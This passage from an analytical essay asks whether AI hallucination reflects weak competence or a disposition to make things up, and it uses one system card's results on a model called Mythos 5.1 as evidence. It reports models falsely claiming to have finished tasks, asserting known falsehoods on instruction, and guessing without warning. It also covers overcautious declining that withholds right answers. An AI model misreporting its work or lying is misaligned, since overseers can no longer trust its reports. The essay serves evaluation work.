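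Anthropic's results suggest that a single label for making things up is too coarse. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error, so about half of the extra answers must have been right. Whether that is a step back depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was more likely than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when it was instructed to and the harm seemed low.

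If a single honesty trait caused all these behaviours, they should have improved or worsened together. They didn't, which is some evidence that making up facts, overselling work and lying on request are separate habits. But this evidence comes from only one model, and Anthropic changed many things at once. Readers could better judge the cause if the system card reported how often the model was right, was wrong and declined to answer, along with its accuracy when it has to guess.

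### What a wrong diagnosis costs

A developer who mistakes a competence failure for a bad disposition mostly loses useful answers. In the earlier example of a model with typical self-knowledge, avoiding 32 wrong answers meant withholding 23 right ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 0.72 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which is probably the case for drug doses but not for birthday party ideas. Overseers can also waste effort looking for deception in a model that merely failed to recall a fact, and may learn to ignore honest reports.

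A developer who mistakes a disposition to make things up for a competence failure will naturally add search or wait for a larger model. Accuracy then rises, but the model still guesses when it doesn't know the answer, so the developer gets no warning of those errors. The developer may also accept the model's reports of success and check its work with copies that share the same tendency.

The first mistake is much easier to discover. Users complain when a model refuses to answer, and researchers can count the declined questions that it gets right when told to guess. The second mistake can make the model's record look better, because the remaining errors are the ones nobody caught. Developers should therefore test for a disposition even when they think a lack of competence is more likely, particularly for models that do long tasks with little supervision. They shouldn't assume a disposition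 without testing, since that leads back to withholding right answers. Testing by varying a stated penalty takes a few thousand queries, which is far less work than retraining a model to fix the wrong fault.
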